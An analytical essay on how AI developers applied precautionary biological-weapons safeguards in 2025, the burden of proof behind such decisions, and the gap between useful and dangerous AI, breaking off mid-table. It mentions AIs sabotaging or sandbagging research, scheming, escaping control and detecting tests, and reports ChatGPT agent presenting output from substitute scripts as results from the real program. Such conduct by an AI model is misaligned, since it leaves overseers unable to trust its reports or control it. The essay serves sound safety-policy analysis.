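# When AI developers could not rule out danger: what precautionary safeguards show about the gap between useful and dangerous AI

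## Capability thresholds, burden of proof and the gap between useful and dangerous

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field, twelve of these companies had published "frontier safety frameworks", policies that tie such tests to precautions. In these policies, a company describes a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and promises stricter safeguards for models that reach it.

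In a precautionary activation, a developer applies the stricter safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, without concluding that it has. Several developers have done this since May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that multiple companies did so in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI similarly announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Three and a half weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

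A developer's announcement that it could not rule out danger is hard to interpret. The model may have become so skilled that serious harm is close. The tests may also have been too easy, too few or too indirect to settle the matter. Even if the model is close to the threshold, useful AI in general hasn't necessarily moved closer to dangerous AI.

### How a threshold policy works

Under the policies, if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set value, the protections must meet a set standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a good example because Anthropic spelled out the steps. The version described here took effect on 14 May 2025, and the company has since replaced it.

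One of its thresholds, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The matching safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protect against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by non-state attackers. Another threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

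Staff first check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they assessed in full. A fourfold rise in "effective compute", which measures both computing power and improvements in training methods, triggers a new assessment, as do six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The assessors then identify the most likely routes to harm and test the model on each. They test versions without safety training, because refusals may make a model look less capable than it is, and they allow for the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could add. They also forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

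The thresholds themselves are less precise than this procedure. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The phrase "significantly help" in CBRN-3 has the same weakness. This vagueness accounts for some of the doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

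### Who has to prove what

A company could apply its safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, or only once it has shown that the model is above it. The two rules lead to the same decision for models that are plainly weak or plainly dangerous, but to different decisions when the evidence is poor.

Anthropic wrote rules for activating safeguards as a precaution before it had to use them, and those rules put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. If its staff cannot show that a model is *sufficiently far* below a capability threshold, the company will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". That margin must allow for improvements that users or thieves might make in the following months, so a model can fail the test even if every assessor believes it is below the threshold today. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that there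 might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

OpenAI's wording is less definite. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones. It required safeguards for systems that "reach" High, but left open how sure the company must be that a system has done so. In the Astra case, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that the system had reached a threshold, which is what Anthropic's rule would have required. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting its framework after Astra came near the Critical threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News,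 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in November 2026, proposing that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Developers face a similar dilemma. If a developer keeps safeguards on until it can show that a model is safe, its mistakes are mostly needless restrictions, which it can lift later, but if it waits for proof of danger before adding them, its mistakes include releasing unprotected models that can help someone kill a great many people. That difference is the best argument for precaution, and it holds even if most precautionary activations turn out to be false alarms.

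### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and the space between

A rule-out test measures an ability that any dangerous model would need, so a model that fails is below the threshold. For AI research, Anthropic used a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do those on its own can't do the whole job of a junior researcher either. Passing proves much less, because the job involves more than tasks of that length. Anthropic said it would begin testing for the full threshold once a model passed.

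A rule-in test is harder, and only a model that has crossed the threshold can pass it. For CBRN-3, it would have to resemble a trial in which people with modest training complete the difficult stages of a harmless stand-in for a weapons project with the model's help, while similar people without the model fail. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift. Such trials are slow and expensive. No stand-in exactly matches a real weapons project, so a negative result does not show that the model is safe.

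A model that has passed the rule-out test but not a rule-in test is in an undecided zone. It can be there simply because nobody has built a good enough rule-in test. Rule-out tests are imperfect too, because failing one proves that a model is weak only if the model was showing its full ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

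### The gap and the margin

Suppose capability runs along a single scale. Let U be the usefulness level, the point at which a model can do some stated kind of valuable work, and let D be the danger threshold. The usefulness–danger gap is D − U. A model with capability c has a margin of D − c.

In this example, U = 60 and D = 100, so the gap is 40. Any model at 70 or above will pass the testers' rule-out test, while passing their rule-in test requires 110. The table shows five successive models.

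| Capability c | Margin D − c | Rule-out test | Rule-in test | Safeguards if the developer must show safety | Safeguards if the developer must show danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | fails | fails | no | no |
| 75 | 25 | passes | fails | yes | no |
| 95 | 5 | passes | fails | yes | no |
| 105 | −5 | passes | fails | yes | no |
| 115 | −15 | passes | passes | yes | yes |

The margin falls from 25 for the model at 75 to 5 for the model at 95 because the developer has built a more capable model. The gap between useful and dangerous remains 40.

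The developer would make the same announcement, that it cannot rule out danger, about the models at 75, 95 and 105, even though the first is far below the threshold and the last is above it. In this example, only models between 60 and 70 are both useful and demonstrably below the threshold. This range, the certifiable gap, would narrow if testers had to rely on an easier rule-out test, even if U and D stayed the same.

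The gap shrinks only if U rises or D falls. U rises if the work that people want from AI becomes more demanding. D falls if a less capable model becomes enough for serious harm, which can happen if attackers find better ways of using models or if laboratory work becomes easier for novices. A company's written threshold may stay the same while this happens. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that new attack methods can call for new safeguards even though the model has not changed.

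The single scale is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems manage some very hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. U and D often concern different skills, and a model could be excellent at programming but poor at virology. A developer then has some hope of improving one skill without the other, but little hope of doing so in AI research, where the useful skill is also the dangerous one.

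### Why anyone needs a gap

For ordinary products, a narrow gap between useful and dangerous AI means cost and inconvenience. The gap matters far more to people who hope to use AI to make later, more powerful AI safe, because they need a system that can do serious safety research but can't yet do great harm.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated this hope most clearly in a series of essays in 2025. He describes a "sweet spot", a zone of development in which AIs can be radically useful for safety but cannot take over the world given the countermeasures people have in place. He thinks slowing down is especially important in this zone, because AI labour can speed up safety work there before AI labour on building stronger AI outpaces that work.

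In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith gives a reason to expect a gap between useful and dangerous AI. He expects that any AI able to escape human control permanently could also do alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, as well as the best human experts. This is partly because such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. He concludes that someone will probably have AIs capable of expert alignment research for at least some period before humans lose control.

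If Carlsmith is right about the skills, U does not lie above D, but this doesn't show how wide the gap is. To conclude that AI will reach U some time before D, we must also assume that progress doesn't jump past both levels at once. He does not claim that the period between them would be long, and he lists too little time as an extremely serious way to fail, along with AIs that sabotage their research or hold back their best work, and research that people cannot judge well enough to trust.

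The words "given the countermeasures" also matter, because better monitoring and security raise Carlsmith's upper limit, the level of capability at which an AI could take over. The sweet spot therefore depends partly on the safeguards people build. Carlsmith even allows that it could include AIs with hostile aims, provided that people can robustly check the AIs' work, get their full effort and block every route to catastrophe. He calls that prospect frightening, would look for another plan first, and would want it to be temporary.

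In *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) had already argued that no AI can be both powerful enough to be useful and too weak to be dangerous. Building a weak and harmless system achieves little, in his view, because some less careful developer will build a dangerous one soon afterwards. The useful system must therefore perform a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To illustrate the power required, he gives the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he does not recommend it. He writes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", and argues that people cannot do anything on that scale by themselves, or they would not need the AI. The AI must therefore think of and carry out things that people can't, which requires too much power for weakness to keep it safe.

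He adds that skills generalize. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and a system that solves the problems people want solved will also be able to solve some they don't want it to solve. He concludes that anyone running a sufficiently useful AI is running one that could kill everybody, and is relying on its design to prevent this, as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on theirs. In the notation above, D lies below U on his view. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, publishes a later edition of the list that replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" but leaves the argument unchanged.

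Much of this disagreement is about where to set U. Yudkowsky sets it at the power to halt every rival, and if AI must do that, his conclusion is hard to avoid. Carlsmith sets it much lower, at research of expert human quality, done fast and in bulk. Good research does not stop a reckless competitor, and Carlsmith accepts this. He writes that restraint in building stronger systems remains extremely important even after alignment research is automated. His plan needs political help that Yudkowsky does not expect.

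The remaining question is whether top-level science requires a dangerous kind of mind. Carlsmith has encountered the view that any AI doing serious science would by default scheme against its makers. He doubts it because a research field can have a distant goal while each AI working in it aims only to complete a limited task. Neither argument rests on tests of a particular model, and a developer's failure to rule out a biological risk does not directly support either one.

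### Misuse by people and the AI's own conduct

In Carlsmith's and Yudkowsky's arguments, the danger is that the AI itself acts against the people who run it. Most danger thresholds instead measure how much a model would help a person who wants to do harm, so they reveal little about the danger in those arguments. Bengio and colleagues classify the two separately, placing biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

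The companies' policies only partly cover the AI's own conduct. For CBRN-3, Anthropic required protection against misuse and theft. For AI R&D-4, it also required a written case that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, High capability in biology and chemistry calls for security controls and misuse safeguards, while High capability in cybersecurity probably also calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and evaluations for long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that, for loss of control, companies across the industry mostly describe open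 research directions rather than safeguards.

What a developer can still do with a model that has crossed a threshold depends on the type of threshold. If it concerns misuse, the developer can screen users, block certain answers and guard the weights, while its own researchers continue working with the model. Anthropic also provided for versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users. If the threshold concerns the AI's own conduct, screening users does not help much, because the danger is already present when a well-meaning researcher gives the model a task. A model could therefore be well past CBRN-3, a misuse threshold, and still be within Carlsmith's sweet spot.

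## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, under different safeguards. Opus 4, the more capable model, was the company's first under ASL-3. Sonnet 4 was released under ASL-2, the baseline protections that had covered every earlier Claude model.

The threshold was CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic's staff had to show that it was "sufficiently far below" that level. The *System Card* (2025), the test report that accompanied the release, states that Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but could not do so for Opus 4. The company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it called the new safeguards precautionary and provisional.

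CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but nearly all the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic worried most about a weapon that could start a pandemic. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. It left radiological and nuclear testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish the results.

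### Why Anthropic acted before it knew

The decision goes back to Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections, but that it had improved on tasks used as proxies for weapons work and that later models would probably soon be near or past the threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would have the stronger protections even if nobody had yet established that it needed them. The company wanted to start early because it expected to revise the protections repeatedly and wanted them ready before they became necessary. In its public announcement, Anthropic described this as refining the protections "before we needed them" and added that it might remove them if further tests cleared the model.

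Under the ASL-3 protections, separate AI models called classifiers read users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that reliably defeat the safeguards. Because the protections were new, it tried this out on Sonnet 3.7 before Opus 4 was ready. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. In a separate report on the safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged weaker protection against attackers who need only a little guidance, or who take a route to a weapon that it had not focused on.

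Because Anthropic had decided in advance to activate the ASL-3 protections, the activation by itself is weak evidence of how capable Opus 4 was. A somewhat less capable model might have received the same safeguards. The test results are stronger evidence, and they distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4.

In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo interviewed Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, for TIME. Kaplan said that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, but wanted to lean towards caution because it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He was concerned that the model could help a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. He mentioned a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu, and said the company's modelling suggested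 that this "might be possible".

When Kaplan said "close enough," he was claiming that the margin was small. That is a stronger claim than the policy required, and it needs separate evidence.

### The planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 outside contractors up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed and its extended reasoning and research tools available. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

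| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

In an earlier round, Sonnet 3.7 had produced an uplift of 1.53× under Deloitte's updated grading scheme. Every participant in the new trial, with or without Claude, had at least one critical failure.

Under limits Anthropic had set, an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable, while 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, below the lower limit, but Anthropic still declined to clear the model because it considered the result too close to that limit.

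Staff had to show that the model was far below the limit, so a result just below it was not enough. Anthropic also regarded a written plan as a much weaker stand-in for a real attack, which involves hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It said it had kept a similar limit anyway to be conservative.

The critical failures are evidence that the danger was lower. A score of 63% is a share of the marks, not a probability of success, and a plan with most of its steps right can still fail because of one wrong step. However, a real attacker would have more than two days to find such mistakes and might have other people to ask.

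### How precise the result was

Anthropic did not state what the ± figures mean, and the answer matters. Suppose that ±13 is a standard deviation, which describes how widely individual participants' scores varied, and that each group had nine people. The average of nine scores then has a standard error of 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17.3% of the control group's 25 and 6.9% of the Opus group's 63. Uplift is the ratio of the two averages, and its relative error is approximately

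√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.187.

To get a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, we divide and multiply the measured ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.187), or about 1.44, which gives roughly 1.7× to 3.6×.

This interval includes 2.8× and excludes 5×. On this reading, the trial gave fairly good evidence that Opus 4 had not reached the level Anthropic considered significantly dangerous, but poor evidence that it was within the acceptable range. If the true uplift were exactly 2.8×, more than a quarter of trials this size would still produce a result of 2.53× or lower.

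The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.1× to 2.5×, all of it below 2.8×. So the trial supports treating the two models differently if ± means a standard deviation. If the ± figures are instead 95% margins on the averages, the intervals widen to about 1.4× to 4.4× for Opus 4 and 0.9× to 3.0× for Sonnet 4, and the trial alone can't rule out 2.8× for Sonnet 4. It is implausible that the figures are standard errors, because the control group's scores would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points around an average of 25. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would mean almost everyone scored near the top or the bottom.

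These intervals account only for chance variation in which nine people were in each group, not for doubts about the grading scheme or about whether planning on paper predicts anything about laboratory work.

A separate problem is that the upper limit, an uplift of 5×, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a critique from the research institute Epoch AI, pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4×.

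The alternative limit, a raw uplift of 0.8, could not be reached with a 25% baseline either. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, the largest possible gain was 0.75. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the difference divided by the assisted group's score. An uplift of 5× is then exactly 0.8, which suggests that they guessed correctly, but the maximum is still 0.75. Even if everyone who used Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the result would have fallen short of Anthropic's mark for significant risk. The trial could therefore rule out significant risk or leave the question open, but it could not confirm that risk.

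A developer's response to an imprecise result depends on whether danger or safety has to be proved. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. In their large trial, plans written with a model's help sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. This requirement guards against false alarms, but it also makes a small trial unlikely to find danger, because small groups seldom produce significant differences. Under Anthropic's rule, a small trial instead makes it hard to clear a model.

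The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how the first approach can go wrong. It describes a small trial that tested whether an early version of Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning to reconstruct a virus. The result was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large effect on it. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. An inconclusive trial can't support that conclusion, and Anthropic, with similar evidence, concluded only that it did not know.

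### The other biology tests

Anthropic ran several more tests against CBRN-3, and they did not agree with one another.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | the same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | experts' average, 22.1% | above | above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
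| Getting round DNA-order screening | a workable design that evades several screening methods | not reached | not reached |
| General laboratory questions, four sets | human level on all four | three of four | not reached |

Of the tests listed, the long virology tasks come closest to measuring what a model can do rather than what it knows. The model had to design both the workflow and the laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, and get every part right. Anthropic decided in advance that a score between 50% and 80% would be inconclusive and call for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored above that range on the first task and within it on the second.

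A score of 0.83 is above Anthropic's rule-in threshold, but the company did not treat it as a rule-in result and wrote only that the scores increased its concern. Its restraint is defensible, because the virology scores probably overstate what a novice would get from the model. Anthropic labelled them "max of 5" and "pass@5", which credit a model with its best attempts out of five. For a different biology test in the same document, it preferred the average answer to the best of thirty because an attacker could not tell which answer was correct, and the same reasoning applies here. Even so, the threshold did not work as a rule-in threshold, which was the purpose Anthropic had given it.

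Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days, looking for places where the models would help an attacker past an obstacle. Their written assessment, which had no pass mark, reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attempts. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Their judgment is informative because they had seen earlier models fail, but readers cannot check it.

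The virology questions with images came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They test practical troubleshooting, and a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Anthropic called the test saturated because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. Both are right in different ways, because the test could still rank models by skill but no longer worked as a rule-out test. A model that Anthropic considered safe had already scored above the 22.1% limit for ruling out danger.

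Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of the 33 knowledge questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the threshold of 27 for a dangerous model. In a rule-out test, a score that low should normally be strong evidence of safety, but Anthropic gave it little weight because outside experts had graded the answers by hand and the scores were unreliable.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed under the lower standard

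Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks. Both scores were in the undecided zone, too high for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic nonetheless wrote in its activation report that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is inaccurate for these two tasks.

A better defence is that Anthropic had some of the further evidence required in the zone. In the planning trial, Sonnet 4 gave only slightly more uplift than Sonnet 3.7, which the company had already cleared. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. However, the trial was less reassuring than it looked because Anthropic used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned further testing and did not expect the results to change its decision.

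The chief executive and the responsible officer therefore had to weigh mixed results for both models. The policy has no formula for deciding whether a virology score of 0.635, an uplift of 1.70× and a mildly worded expert report amount to "sufficiently far below". The comparison with earlier models seems to have mattered most, because Sonnet 4, unlike Opus 4, resembled a model that Anthropic had already judged safe.

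This way of deciding has a weakness that Anthropic identified when discussing another test and compared to boiling a frog. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a series of small improvements can cross an important line without any one of them causing alarm.

### Ruling out the next threshold

When Anthropic applies ASL-3 as a precaution, its policy requires it to confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, is the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic said it was confident that Opus 4 was well below this threshold.

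The evidence was weaker than that confidence suggests. One bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days exploring weapon design with the models and found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Both new models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. Many of their answers on the other two scored above it, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes look up results instead of working them out. On questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41 ± 0.1. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 0.10, so Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 probably both did far better than experts would, and Anthropic called the result only weak evidence of safety.

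*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies usually don't explain why results that often seem strong should indicate safety, and that they do too little to draw out their models' full ability. This criticism has less force against the main Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic made no claim of safety in that decision. It applies more strongly to the two claims Anthropic did make, that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4 and that Sonnet 4 was below CBRN-3.

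The journalist Garrison Lovely raised a related objection in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning of ASL-4. By May 2025 its policy described the next thresholds in general terms but did not include those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. One of Lovely's readers asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, given that it had never determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Commitments of this kind do have a gap, because a duty that begins when a model "reaches" a level may never take effect if the company only ever acts as though the model had reached it.

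Later writers have also failed to distinguish a precaution from a finding that the model had crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the status of Opus 4 as "CB-1 crossed (precautionary)". CB-1 is Anthropic's 2026 threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic had said in May 2025 that it did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed any threshold.

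### Epoch AI's critique

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk, starting from the Opus 4 decision. They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because the tests made the danger plausible and could not exclude it.

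Ho and Berg's doubts about the evidence of danger are well founded in the case of Opus 4, because no test involved laboratory work. Sceptics stress the manual skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, and the difficulty of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. A two-day writing exercise measures neither. Ho and Berg did not think this settled the matter in the sceptics' favour, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic also reported disagreement among the experts it had surveyed and said that it had funded longer studies. A later laboratory trial addressed the question directly.

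Their second charge was opacity, though Anthropic did better here than its competitors. By Ho and Berg's count, it described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic was the only company to publish a danger limit for individual tests. But it left out the grading scheme, the range of scores, the origin of the limits and the meaning of ±. Keeping the grading scheme secret may be sensible, since a list of the steps that matter could help an attacker. Disclosing that scores stop at 100%, or that ±13 is a standard deviation, would not help anyone build a weapon. Without those two facts, outsiders can't tell whether the trial cleared Sonnet 4 or whether the trial could have shown danger at all.

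*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the Opus 4 document and two other companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, to find changes that would help readers understand the results. According to Gupta and colleagues, researchers working on the standard found no model report that met all its criteria.

Their third conclusion, that the precaution was justified, follows if one accepts that the developer must show that its model is safe, but it doesn't follow from the quality of the tests alone. If poor tests and a plausible danger were enough, Anthropic should also have applied the protections to Sonnet 4, and perhaps to Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on the same virology questions. The better argument for treating Opus 4 differently is that several kinds of evidence agreed: its uplift was a full point above that of Sonnet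 3.7, its virology scores were substantially higher, and experienced testers noticed a change. This supports Kaplan's claim that the model was closer to the threshold than its predecessors, though nobody could say how close, because Anthropic had no test that located the threshold.

A company also has to test for a danger before it can report that it could not rule it out. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. They considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how it would have performed in Anthropic's planning trial. The public warning about biological weapons in May 2025 came from the company that had published the most tests, so the warning was a poor guide to which companies' models were the most dangerous.

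## ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, July and August 2025

Within three months of the release of Claude Opus 4, two of Anthropic's competitors also put stricter biological safeguards on models they could not show were below a danger threshold. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and for GPT-5 on 7 August. Google DeepMind did it for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. The two companies gave different reasons for their decisions.

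ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and draw on a user's files to carry out long tasks. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in this area if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

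Most of the published results compare the agent with o3, an earlier OpenAI model from the same family, and not with the tools of 2021. If the agent only equals o3, that is reassuring only if o3 was below the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. By July it was no longer willing to make that claim about the agent.

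### Small gains that add up

OpenAI said that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was somewhat better. The company believed that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together push a model over the threshold.

The decision was based on a trend rather than any single test result. This approach addresses the problem Anthropic had compared to boiling a frog. Suppose the danger threshold is 100 and a developer has good evidence that a model at 88 is safe. Each new model gains 4 points, but the developer's tests can't detect a difference smaller than 5. The next three models, at 92, 96 and 100, each look no better than the one before. A developer who clears every model because it resembles its predecessor will clear all three, including the one at the threshold. Comparing the newest model with the one at 88 would reveal the 12-point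 gain.

The cumulative argument is a good reason not to rely on comparisons with the previous model. But it is a poor guide to the margin, because it assumes that earlier models were near the threshold, which needs its own evidence. OpenAI didn't state how large a total gain would cross the threshold, or which model it was measuring from. The argument also doesn't explain why the precaution began with this model, since someone could have made it about o3 and can make it about every later model until a test locates the threshold.

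It also assumes that the small gains are real and are in abilities an attacker needs. The agent's results support this for some abilities but not others.

### Mixed results

| Test | Human scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions with images | average 40% | above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols, 108 questions | median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | best of the models tested, but below 42% |
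| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th-percentile PhD 63%, expert consensus 80% | between 63% and 80% |

The virology test could no longer rule out danger, since even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average. The tacit-knowledge test covers things that people usually learn by doing an experiment or by knowing someone who has. All the models scored above the 63% mark on that test, so the agent's score did not distinguish it from the others.

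The protocol questions gave the best evidence of safety. For each question, the testers put a serious error into a published procedure, described the failed result and asked how to fix it. The agent scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, but that comparison had already proved sensitive to how the test was run. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3, just above the median expert, and lowered the figure after doing more to stop the model from looking up answers.

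SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff tested a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests. They judged it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better on those that rewarded finding and analysing many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions from SecureBio's hardest biology test, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

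SecureBio had picked those ten questions because they depended on searching the literature and o3 usually got them wrong. On the whole test, o3 scored 44% when SecureBio ran it for the GPT-5 release. Questions chosen because o3 fails them will favour almost any model that fails on different questions, so the agent's score of four against o3's 1.5 exaggerates the general difference between them. Chance is a less likely explanation, since a model with a 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about 5% of the time. The agent was probably better at this kind of search, but ten questions can't show by how much.

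Other SecureBio results were less impressive. The agent scored below o3 on two sets of practical biology questions, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. In another task it failed to install a protein-design program, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program, which is a serious weakness in an assistant for someone who can't check its work.

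### What the experts and the novices showed

OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse their requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, and it could reduce days of research to minutes. It was weaker at carrying out tasks itself.

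The experts thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills. The agent made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced user by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

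The High threshold concerns novices, but the experts expected the largest benefit for people with more training. OpenAI had anticipated this and also designed its safeguards against a second route to harm, in which the model helps experts with known biological threats. Strong help for graduate students is only indirect evidence that a novice could succeed, and expensive errors are evidence against that.

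A separate trial did involve novices, who were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on producing a dangerous agent, one with ChatGPT agent and one with search engines but no language model.

| Quiz topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
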